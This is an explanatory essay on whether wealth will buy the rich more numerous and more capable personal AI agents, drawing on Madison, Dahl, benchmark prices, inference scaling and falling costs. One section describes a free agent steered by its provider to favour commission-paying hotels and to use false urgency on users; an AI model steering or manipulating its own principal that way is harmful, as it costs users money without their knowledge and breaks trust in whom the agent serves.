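# Wealth and unequal capability in personal AI agents

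## The worry about wealth and personal AI agents

A personal AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals for one person over many steps, such as searching, comparing, bargaining, booking and paying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Large technology companies now offer such agents to the public, and some of the people behind them expect almost everyone to have one. The worry is that even if everyone has an agent, the rich will have more of them, and much better ones. Wealth would then bring an advantage in bargaining and organising on top of its existing advantages. A rich minority might get its way against everyone else more often than its numbers or its money alone would allow.

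The people who propose universal agents mostly expect them to make people more equal. In Meta's open letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg looked forward to "everyone having a personal superintelligence that helps you achieve your goals". He contrasted this with a future in which a central authority directs AI to do all valuable work and people live on a dole of its output. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (September 2026) billed the company's new agent as the first "Built for Everyone". Its abilities are modest so far. Heer's *Muse Is What Meta Means by 'Personal Superintelligence'* (2026) repeats a journalist's list of its free services (filling out forms, grabbing reservations, paying bills) and adds that software could do few of the items on Heer's own to-do list. OpenAI released a rival called Dots three weeks after Muse, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meet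 OpenAI's "dots"*.

In the more ambitious version, agents represent every person in every negotiation that affects them. Alex Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes agents as "our faithful representatives" that find partners, negotiate terms and check that the other side delivers. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, builds a political theory on the same idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier starts from the economist Ronald Coase's point that a polluter and a neighbour could settle privately if bargaining took little time and money. It usually takes too much of both, especially for large groups of people who each lose a little. Krier argues that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's emissions. Pattison, Boulos and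 colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, similarly hope that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy.

Krier grants that equally capable agents would not make people equal. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now, however well his agent bargains. But the hopeful case still depends on agents being roughly comparable, or at least good enough to bargain effectively against stronger ones.

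### Faction, property and crossing divisions

A much older argument holds that a minority cannot simply impose itself on a large and varied society. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison asked how popular government could survive faction. By a faction he meant a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the good of the community. He concluded that a government could only control the effects of faction, because removing its causes would require either abolishing liberty, which would be worse than faction itself, or giving every citizen the same opinions and interests, which is impossible.

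Madison thought a minority faction could simply be outvoted by the majority. A majority faction was harder to control, and his remedy was a large republic. A large republic takes in more interests than a small one, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing others. If it does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He added that people who know their purpose is unjust distrust one another, and that this distrust grows with the number of people who must agree to a plan.

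Property fits awkwardly into this scheme. Madison called its unequal distribution "the most common and durable source of factions", ahead of religion, theories of government and attachment to rival leaders. He thought that owners and non-owners, and creditors and debtors, had always formed distinct interests and always would. But he feared the poorer faction, and his examples of wicked projects are paper money, the abolition of debts and an equal division of property. The worry about AI agents concerns the richer one, which he dealt with in a sentence or two. He wrote that a minority might "clog the administration" and even convulse the society, but that it could not carry out its plans under constitutional forms.

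That reassurance assumes that the matter comes to a vote and that members of the majority can find one another. But people usually don't vote on rents, wages or insurance settlements. Madison relied on the difficulty of finding allies and agreeing on a plan to hold back large groups. A capable agent might reduce that difficulty for whoever has one. Krier hopes this will happen for everybody, but if only a minority has such agents, the difficulty remains for the rest.

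Political scientists have since restated Madison's point about variety in terms of cleavages, which are lasting divisions in a society, such as class, region or religion, along which people form political sides. Cleavages are cross-cutting when they divide people differently, so that opponents on one are often allies on another. A rich northerner and a poor northerner may fight over taxes and then both support a northern railway. Cleavages are reinforcing when they divide people the same way. If everyone in the north is rich and everyone in the south is poor, the same people oppose each other over both taxes and the railway. Neither side expects to want the other's help later, so neither has a reason to go easy on the other. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Cross-cutting cleavages keep both the rich and the poor from forming a solid bloc.

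### Dispersed and cumulative inequalities

Cleavages describe who is on which side, but not what resources each side has. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) examined those resources in a study of politics in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl, a political scientist, counted wealth, social standing, knowledge, public office and popularity with voters as political resources, and asked whether people who were better off in one were also better off in the others. He called the inequalities cumulative if they were, and dispersed if different people led in different resources.

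New Haven had been through both. Before 1840 a tiny patrician elite had the highest social standing, the best education, the most wealth and the leading positions in church, business and government. Industrial entrepreneurs then took over the wealth and the key posts, leaving the patricians with their standing and education. Politicians from immigrant working-class families, whom Dahl called the ex-plebes, came next. They had one very important resource, popularity with voters, which won them office and, with it, legal authority and city jobs to hand out.

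The city was still unequal. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, made up fewer than one in 1,600 of its taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real estate. But the leaders in one resource were no longer the leaders in all of them. Dahl thought this mattered because a single set of leaders who agreed with one another could pool everything they had, and ordinary citizens would depend on them for information about the alternatives. Divided leaders can counter one another's persuasion. Critics of his account of the city include the sociologist G. William Domhoff. Even in Dahl's own picture, as Domhoff relates it in *Who Rules America?*, the downtown business community could often block proposals that hurt its economic interests, though it seldom initiated anything.

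Agent capability would be a new entry on Dahl's list. It is the total amount a principal's agents can get done, given their quality, their number and the computing power they may use. The new resources of the nineteenth century broke up the New Haven oligarchy because they went to new people. Agent capability, however, is for sale from the start, so the wealthiest people are the obvious first buyers. This is a reason to suspect that it would accumulate with wealth rather than disperse, but we can't confirm that without knowing what better agents cost and how much better they are.

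### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from inequality in three dimensions: people's access to agents, the quality of those agents, and their number.

Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. Someone has to offer one, the law has to permit it, the infrastructure has to exist, and the person needs the money, language and skill to use it. Quality covers how well a single agent reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which outside systems it can operate, and its disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service). Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and the use of outside systems to matter most for inequality. They note that good reasoning may become cheap while the owners of databases and payment systems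 still decide whose agents get access. Quantity is how many agents a principal can run. Many agents can try several approaches to a task at once, and a group of modest but varied agents sometimes outperforms a single advanced one. Near-copies of the same agent add much less because their work overlaps.

Of the gaps listed above, Meta's promise of an agent for everyone addresses only availability. The worry is mostly about quality and quantity, which could remain very unequal even if everyone had an agent. Sharp and colleagues think something like this is likely, with broad access to basic systems and continued inequality in the most valuable uses. Krier is less worried, and observes that a billionaire's phone today is no better than anyone else's. That is true, and it may turn out to be true of a single agent as well. But five hundred agents might search a great many contracts or approach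 a great many possible allies in an afternoon, whereas nobody gains much from carrying five hundred phones. Krier also wants governments or charities to pay for baseline agents. Sharp and colleagues discuss a related idea, "universal basic agency", which would give citizens a right to an agent of sufficient quality.

Sharp and colleagues see two differences between inequality in AI agents and the digital divide, the older gap between people with and without computers and internet access. First, a principal who runs many agents at once is more like an employer directing a workforce than like the owner of a better tool. Second, agents deal directly with one another, so contests that used to depend on people's own choices may depend on their agents' choices. This second difference means that one person's better agent can leave another person worse off. A household with a slow internet connection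 lost time, but its neighbour's fast connection took little away from it. When two agents haggle over the price of a used car, every pound that one principal saves is a pound that the other loses. An agent's worth then depends on the agent it faces, and an agent that was adequate last year can become a weak one because somebody else upgraded. The quantity to watch is therefore the capability gap, the difference in agent capability between two principals who deal or compete with each other.

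Firms have long set prices by algorithm, and Sharp and colleagues cite research in which such algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. AI agents would differ by handling a wider range of dealings and by acting for consumers as well as firms.

### A hundred people in two regions

A small example shows how the two possible outcomes differ. Suppose 100 people, 20 of them rich, live in two regions of 50. Each region has 10 rich people and 40 poor ones, so wealth is unrelated to region. Everyone has an agent, and 20 of the agents are much better than the others.

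Suppose a lottery decides who gets the 20 good agents. Since 20 of the 100 people are rich, on average 4 of the good agents go to rich people and 16 to poor people. The number going to rich people is usually between 1 and 7, and the chance that they get all 20 is about one in 5 × 10²⁰. On average, a fifth of each group has a good agent, so capability becomes one more division that cuts across existing ones, including wealth.

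Suppose the seller holds an auction and the rich outbid everyone else, so all 20 good agents go to the 20 rich people. The rich are still split evenly between north and south, so each region still has 10 good agents and neither has an advantage when they quarrel over a railway. But when the rich and poor quarrel, the rich have all 20 good agents. In Dahl's terms, the inequality has become cumulative, even though where people live and what else they care about haven't changed.

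The overlap of wealth and capability is the degree to which the richest principals also have the most capable agents. If *x* of the 20 good agents belong to rich people, the overlap can be measured as (*x* − 4)/16, which is 0 at the lottery's average and 1 after the auction. When *x* = 12, the overlap is one half, and 60% of the rich have a good agent, compared with 10% of the poor. The overlap is negative if a public scheme equips the poor first.

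The example leaves out how much better the good agents are. If they were only a little quicker at booking restaurants, it would matter little who had them. Having a better agent also doesn't change anyone's vote. The poor still outnumber the rich by 80 to 20, so the rich would need 31 of them as allies to win a vote.

### The claim as a chain of links

Several steps separate the auction from a rich minority that out-negotiates and out-organises everyone else, and each can fail independently.

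1. Money buys capability. A principal who spends more gets agents that accomplish noticeably more. This fails if the best agents are cheap, or if extra spending soon stops helping.
2. Capability follows wealth. The rich really do end up with the most capable agents, so that the overlap is close to 1. This can fail even where money buys capability, for instance if the rich do not bother to spend it, or if employers, unions or governments equip other people just as well.
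3. Stronger agents win better deals. The side with the better agent takes more of the surplus, the total gain from a deal that the parties divide between them. This fails where something other than skill fixes the terms, such as a posted price or a good outside option, which is what a party gets if the negotiation breaks down. Anthropic's Project Deal, an experiment in which agents of unequal strength traded for people, bears on this link.
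4. Stronger agents also organise better. A well-equipped minority finds allies, holds together and divides its opponents faster than the majority can respond. This fails if agents help large, scattered groups more than small ones, which is what Krier expects.
5. The advantage grows. The winners spend their gains on still better agents. This fails if cheap agents keep catching up.

The links depend on one another only loosely. Capability could follow wealth to some extent even if money bought very little of it, because, as Sharp and colleagues point out, what people get out of an agent also depends on skills and knowledge that are unevenly spread. A rich principal might do well in every private deal and still lose every election, or the reverse. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance. They are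 probably not independent, since a wide gap in quality would make several of them more likely at once, which raises the figure. The poor could also lose even if only part of the chain holds, because slightly worse terms on every lease and loan would add up over a lifetime, even if the rich never organised anything.

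## What more money buys in an AI agent

Most people pay for AI agents through a monthly subscription with a usage allowance. Firms, programmers and heavy users can instead pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Sellers charge more for the output tokens a model writes than for the input tokens it reads.

Extra money can buy a stronger model, more computing power for each task, more agents running at once or faster output. A rich principal can also pay for things that AI companies don't usually sell, such as private data and staff. The gain in what an agent can do ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on the purchase.

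### Subscription plans

When OpenAI launched its Dots in September 2026, subscribers had to pay at least $100 a month to have one. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to its $20 plan, Plus, on December 2. A month earlier, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had called the agents "compute-heavy". OpenAI made room for more users by sending some tasks to models that need less computing power than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It estimates that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

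ChatGPT's free plan doesn't include Dot, and neither does Go, which cost $8 a month in spring 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*. People on these plans can use Meta's Muse, which does some of the same chores for free. Like OpenAI, Anthropic reserves some of what it offers for paying customers, including its strongest generally available model, Claude Fable 5.2.

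Paying more than $20 a month for ChatGPT mostly buys more use of the same models. Plus subscribers can already use GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex, ChatGPT's tools for office tasks and programming, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Only Pro and business customers get GPT-6 Pro, a version that runs on Astra. The three Pro plans cost $100, $200 and $500 a month and differ mainly in usage allowance and speed.

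OpenAI has had trouble deciding how much use to sell at these prices. Fortune (2024) reported the first $200 plan in December 2024, at ten times the price of Plus. By September 2026 demand for GPT-6 Astra was so heavy that OpenAI turned away new $200 subscribers for nearly three weeks, then readmitted them with about half the old allowance (Keverenge 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). On September 29 it launched the $500 plan and announced that it would halve existing $200 subscribers' allowance too (Constantin 2026, *A new renaissance of creativity*). Subscribers complained, and a month later OpenAI dropped the cut (McNeal 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Everyone on the $200 plan now has the old allowance. OpenAI also doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 and $500 plans and left Plus unchanged (OpenAI,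 *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*).

OpenAI doesn't publish exact allowances. In spring 2026 it advertised the $100 plan as having five times the limits of Plus and the $200 plan as having twenty times, according to a user's quotation in *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*, a thread on the company's forum. A French report, *OpenAI lance une nouvelle formule « ChatGPT Pro » à 500 $*, put the $500 plan at 25 times, presumably also compared with Plus. If so, October's doubling took it to about 50 times the usage of Plus for 25 times the price, which would be a bulk discount for heavy users. But OpenAI warns that a doubled allowance doesn't guarantee twice as many finished tasks. A Dot's usage counts separately from these allowances.

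Even the $500 plan costs only $6,000 a year, which a comfortable professional could afford. A billionaire's advantage over a millionaire would instead come from spending more on tokens, which has no such ceiling, and on the people and data that support the agent.

### Stronger models

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. Fable 5.2 meets that standard on 41.3% of projects, nearly twice Opus 5.5's 21.3%.

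Price and quality are much less closely related when more models and tests are compared. The scores in the table below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the prices come from that source and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Besides the Remote Labor Index, the table includes OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well an agent operates a computer, and AA-Briefcase, which compares office work head to head and ranks it using Elo points, as in chess.

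| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Remote Labor Index | OSWorld 2.1 | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 20.8% | 79.5% | 1,569 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 17.9% | 83.5% | 1,669 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 41.3% | 89.3% | 1,785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 21.3% | 87.2% | 1,800 |

Opus 5.5 is the cheapest of the four and beats both of the most expensive models on all three tests. Fable 5.2 beats it by a wide margin on freelance projects and by two points in operating a computer, but does not lead it in the office-work ranking. Much of what a personal agent does today, such as clicking through booking sites and paying bills, looks more like operating a computer than completing a freelance project. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. A stronger model should matter more for long, difficult jobs,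 such as contesting a tax assessment or checking a company's accounts before buying it, and rich people have more of these jobs.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, compares them by cost per task to account for some models using many more tokens than others. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task on the firm's Intelligence Index, while its closest rivals at 61 points cost between $0.94 and $1.23. So a buyer could pay more than twice as much without getting a higher score on that index.

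Even where a higher price does buy a higher score, a buyer may not learn much from the score. Suppose a cheap model gets 36 points on an index of this kind, and a strong one gets 44 at fifty times the cost per task. It's hard to know what the extra eight points are worth in a dispute with a landlord. They may be worth very little if both sides' agents can read the lease correctly, or a lot if only one of them finds the clause that matters.

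Paying by the task also reduces the advantage of the rich on important tasks. If the better agent costs a dollar per task and the worse one two cents, almost anyone can afford the better one for a mortgage or a divorce, though most people can't afford to use it for everything, all day, as a rich person can. For a single important deal, not knowing that it calls for a strong model may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

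### More computing power for each task

Until late 2024, rich people mostly got the same chatbot model as anyone else who paid about a dollar a day. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, that this was ending. He compared AI assistance in that period to Coca-Cola, citing Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as the bum on the corner and no amount of money can buy a better one.

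Ord's reason is that inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to work on a task, must be paid for on every task. A company pays for training only once, and every user benefits from the same trained model. OpenAI's reasoning models, starting with o1 in 2024, gave better answers when they used more inference compute, so users with more money could buy better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that used the most.

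The returns follow a rough pattern. OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest has a logarithmic scale for compute, so each step along it multiplies compute instead of adding a fixed amount. If accuracy rises in a straight line on such a chart, it follows the formula

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

where *a* is the accuracy at one unit of compute and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose *a* is 40%, *b* is 10 percentage points and a unit costs $1. Then $1 buys 40% accuracy, $10 buys 50%, $100 buys 60% and $1,000 buys 70%. The first ten extra points cost $9 and the last ten cost $900. What counts is the ratio between two people's budgets. Someone who spends ten times as much as a rival is ten points ahead, whether the rival spends $1 or $100. The line has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

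Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute would then be worth about 25 times the training compute. He expects the gains to be largest on tasks that take people a long time, require methodical reasoning or have answers that can be checked. A user might sensibly spend a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and nothing extra on a question that calls for intuition.

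Data from 2026 support Ord's view that spending more improves performance, but suggest that the gain per extra dollar is often small. Sellers now let users choose an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In Artificial Analysis's September comparison, moving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest setting to its highest raised its score from 59 to 61 and its cost per task by about half, from $0.63 to $0.95.

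Scores level off more clearly on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that measures whether an agent's changes to a real open-source program are good enough to accept. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its High setting cost $6.72 per task and almost exactly matched Opus 5.5 at its Max setting, which scored 45.5%. Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% at its Xhigh setting but scored lower at Max, its most expensive setting, which cost $44.70 per task. Running Fable 5.2 at Max instead of High therefore cost nearly seven times as much and gained less than about four points.

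The same test shows that token prices can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. Opus 5.5's tokens cost half as much as Fable 5.2's, but matching Fable's performance with Opus cost nearly twice as much per task ($12.82 compared with $6.72). Opus must have used about four times as many tokens.

Ord wrote that many techniques of the time hit plateaus that no amount of compute could overcome, though AI companies were quickly pushing those limits back. His scenario also assumed that progress in training would slow down, so that most gains would come from inference compute. Training progress hasn't slowed in that way. Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on the Remote Labor Index at a token price 20% lower. A person who bought the better model in November got more than someone who ran the older one at its highest setting.

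### More agents at once

One reason to run several agents is that a task may need several tries. Suppose an agent completes a kind of project 21% of the time, roughly Opus 5.5's rate on the Remote Labor Index, and its principal can recognise a good result. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.79*ᵏ*, or 51% for three attempts and about 90% for ten. Three attempts by Opus 5.5, the cheaper model, would then beat one attempt by Fable 5.2. But copies of a model tend to fail on the same projects for the same reasons, and if they always did, ten attempts would be no better than one.

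Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number and variety of agents in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. Using three small open models, they had groups of 2 to 16 agents vote on or debate, for four rounds, the answers to questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, logic and medicine. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, while mixed groups kept improving up to about eight. In voting, two agents with different models and different instructions averaged 67.7%, against 65.3% for sixteen identical agents. The best mixed groups reached 76.9%. Most of the benefit came from using different models, since varying only the instructions never got a voting group above 66.0%.

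They attribute this to the number of effective channels, meaning lines of reasoning that really differ from one another. If a new channel has a chance α of turning up a given piece of missing evidence, then on their assumptions *K* channels leave on average at most (1 − α)*ᴷ* of the original uncertainty about the answer. With an α of 0.3, four channels leave at most 24% and eight leave at most 6%. But sixteen nearly identical agents may amount to hardly more than one channel. On a set of science questions, Yang and colleagues estimated the number of channels from how much the agents' written reasoning varied, and got 1.2 for identical agents and only 1.5 for the most varied groups.

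*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) compared teams of agents that have different roles but run on the same model with a single agent that plays each role in turn within one conversation. In tests that included coding, shopping and travel planning, the single agent did just as well and cost less, because it didn't have to process the shared material again for every role. But it has to work through the steps one after another, so a team can still be worth paying for when its members work in parallel and time is short.

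A buyer who wants a team of agents needn't buy an expensive one for every position. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team from a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A lead agent planned the work and assigned tasks to three helpers that could search the web, run code or read files. When the lead agent reasoned explicitly, the team tied with a single 32-billion-parameter agent at 23.0% on GAIA, a test of practical assistant tasks. The team scored higher on a mathematics contest, 55% to 45%, and lower on the other three benchmarks. The quality of the planner mattered far more than that of the helpers. Replacing the helpers with much smaller ones made no difference on GAIA, and replacing them with much larger ones added 0.6 points.

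Whether a team of agents helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups on six benchmarks and found that results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial reasoning that divides neatly into parts, to 70% worse, on planning in which each step depends on the one before. Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. This last result may matter most for the future, because Yang, Xu and Żywot and their colleagues all used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models may gain less from working in teams, or they may coordinate better. Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents on engineering work.

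All of these experiments put many agents on one problem. A rich principal might instead give a thousand agents different jobs, such as getting quotes from a thousand suppliers. Overlap between their answers then doesn't matter, but returns still diminish because each extra quote lowers the expected best price by less. Suppose suppliers' prices for a machine are spread evenly between $900 and $1,100, and each quote costs 50 cents. The lowest of *n* quotes will on average be 900 + 200/(*n* + 1) dollars, which is $1,000 for one quote, $950 for three and $920 for nine. A buyer who wants one machine should stop at 19 quotes, because the next would save less than 50 cents on average, and can expect to pay $910 for the machine.

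A buyer who wants a hundred machines saves a hundred times as much from each dollar off the price, so it's worth getting 199 quotes, which brings the expected price to $901 per machine. Including the cost of searching, the small buyer pays $919.50 per machine and the large buyer about $902, a difference of just under 2%. Their agents are equally good and pay the same for each quote, but the large buyer has more at stake in each search, as rich principals usually do.

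### Faster output

Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 doubles the token price, to $16 for input and $80 for output, and produces text up to 2.5 times as fast. Running GPT-6 Astra on Ultrafast, OpenAI's fastest setting, uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate. Only the $500 plan offers Ultrafast for Astra. The $200 plan offers it only for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex, and subscribers on cheaper plans can't buy credits to unlock the rest.

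Faster output doesn't improve the quality of an agent's work, and it's worth very little for most errands because the agent spends some of its time waiting for websites to load or people to reply. Speed matters more when several agents are competing for one underpriced flat or the last seats at a concert, since an agent can lose by arriving a second late. If everyone paid for fast mode, though, nobody would gain an advantage from it.

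Good design can also save time without a premium price. The 8-billion-parameter team that Żywot and colleagues built took 7.9 seconds per query with explicit reasoning off, compared with 32.9 seconds for the single larger agent.

### Private data, tools and staff

An agent that can't look anything up or act on what it finds is of limited use, however well it reasons. On the GAIA test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.5% with explicit reasoning but no tools, and 21.8% once it could search the web, run code and read files. The 32-billion-parameter model without tools scored only 11.5%, so adding tools raised the score much more than quadrupling the model's size. On difficult science questions, however, tools lowered the smaller model's score from 50.0% to 45.5%, because it looked things up when it would have done better to answer without searching.

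Anyone can give an agent those tools. A wealthy principal can also pay for private records of what comparable businesses sold for, or a live feed of market prices. No experiment described here measured how much such data improves an agent's results. It may matter because bargaining often depends on what each side knows, and even a cleverer model can't work out an unpublished sale price. Sharp and colleagues add that firms with exclusive data may build better agents, attract more customers with them and collect still more data. A person who uses a hosted model may not even be able to adapt it to their own records, because the provider controls the model.

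Somebody also has to connect these things and decide how the agents divide the work. The experiments by Żywot and colleagues suggest how much a good arrangement can help. Their smaller model scored 4.8% on GAIA and 18.3% on the mathematics contest with no tools and no explicit reasoning. It scored 23.0% and 55.0% when the researchers gave it helpers, a shared record of intermediate results and a lead agent that reasoned before acting. A rich family can hire an engineer to set up the agents and a specialist to check their output.

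That advantage may not last. Xu and colleagues had one model design and revise the working arrangements for another over twenty rounds, without an engineer adjusting each version by hand. Sharp and colleagues also expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to delegate in ordinary language. That prediction doesn't cover how much a person's skill in instructing an agent affects a negotiation. Knowledge of a particular business will probably be harder to replace. An engineer can set up an agent to search for buildings, but it takes someone who knows the local market to notice that a cheap building has the wrong kind of lease.

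### An agent that works only for its principal

If users don't pay for an agent, the money may come from advertisers or from sellers who pay for referrals, which gives the provider a reason to favour them. Meta, which offers Muse free, has long made nearly all its money from advertising. Suppose an agent has to choose between two similar hotel rooms, one for $100 and one for $108, and the second hotel pays the provider a $10 commission. An agent that serves only its user would book the cheaper room, but a provider that wants the commission can have its agent list the $108 room first and mention breakfast as a selling point.

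Tests of reasoning would miss this difference in quality, since the steered agent may be just as clever as the loyal one. It may also be better at persuading its principal. Sharp and colleagues worry that companies' agents could make greater use of false urgency and hidden information, which are already common in online shops. They hope that consumers' agents will expose such tricks, but that defence fails if the consumer's agent has a share in the sale. Sharp and colleagues cite a paper by Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) whose title presents the choice as "agent advocates, not platform agents".

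A provider can charge its users and still take commissions, so a subscription doesn't guarantee loyalty. But it gives the provider another way to earn money, and its price can be modest compared with what a user could lose to steering. A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year. A household that makes $10,000 of purchases a year through a free agent would lose the same amount if steering added 2.4% to the cost of those purchases. The household might never find out, because it wouldn't see the offers its agent passed over. Sharp and colleagues also expect people with fewer other resources to rely more heavily on their agents. A rich person who doubts a recommendation can ask an accountant or a second agent, while someone who depends on a single free agent is less likely to notice a problem.

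## How closely agent capability would follow wealth

Money can buy a more capable agent. How far ahead this puts the rich depends on how closely the ranking of people by agent capability matches their ranking by wealth, and on how large the capability gap is between people at the top and people further down.

Even if agent capability followed wealth perfectly, a tiny gap in capability would do little harm. If every rich person spent $21 a month on agents and everyone else spent $20, the rich would have the most capable agents, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. Under the lottery in the example of the hundred people, the gap could be large, but the rich as a group would gain nothing from it.

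The overlap measure in that example covers only the match. For a full ranking, statisticians often use Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's rank by wealth and rank by capability. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Take five people whose agents rank in the same order as their wealth, and suppose an employer gives the fourth-richest an agent better than anyone else's. That person rises three places and three others drop one place each, so Σ*d*² is 12 and ρ falls from 1 to 0.4. In a whole country, employers would have to do this for a great many people to move ρ that far.

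### A gap that survives falling prices

An invented scale shows how the gap behaves when prices fall. Suppose an agent's score depends on what its principal spends:

score = 40 + 5 × log₁₀(monthly spending in dollars).

Each tenfold increase in spending adds five points to a buyer's score, so returns diminish as the last section described. The table gives three buyers' scores before and after a tenfold fall in prices.

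| Monthly spending | Score at today's prices | Score after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| $500 | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| $50,000 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

Everyone can buy ten times as much as before, so everyone gains five points. The $20 buyer has a noticeably better agent but is still 17 points behind the $50,000 buyer.

The gap closes only on tasks where a cheap agent already does as well as possible. Suppose contesting a parking fine takes a score of 50 and a higher score adds nothing. At today's prices the $20 agent fails, but after the price fall all three agents succeed. Sharp and colleagues think a "good-enough tier" may serve most basic uses in this way, even if the best systems remain better. Haggling is different, because an agent that scores 51.5 may not help much against one that scores 68.5.

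Making up 17 points takes 2,500 times the spending. If the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, a buyer spending $20 a month would wait about three and a half to five years for the agent that $50,000 a month buys today, and by then $50,000 a month would buy a better one.

### How fast prices are falling

Those rates come from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how the cost of reaching a given test score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on a test by the lowest price per token on the market. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost fell about five- to tenfold a year on difficult science questions and contest mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was similar but rested on only 21 data points.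 The paper attributes roughly a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell fastest, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band. An agent that only the rich can afford today may therefore be cheap fairly soon.

But the newest agents don't necessarily get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on science questions accompanied higher spending, so performance would have improved about half as fast for someone on a fixed budget as for someone who kept paying for the best models. On the invented scale, the rich buyer doesn't stay at $50,000, so the gap widens. The effect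 was much weaker in mathematics and software engineering, where the buyer on a fixed budget kept up better.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a research group's reply to Toby Ord's work on inference costs, also estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In one example, a model called o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to answer 27% of the questions on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. By December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, and although its tokens cost more, the total cost was about a third as much. If costs fell tenfold a year, a $50,000 job would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere, so the true fall may be slower.

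The price of a token has fallen more slowly than the price of a given result. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the token price halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. After three years at those rates, an economy buyer would get 6.6 times as many tokens for the same money and a mid-tier buyer 3.8 times as many. On the invented scale, that narrows the gap between them by only 1.2 points.

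### How far open-weight models lag behind

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and no company can reserve it for its most expensive plan. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open models gave the best value on science questions at low and moderate cost, while closed models scored highest.

From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on a general index compiled by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months.

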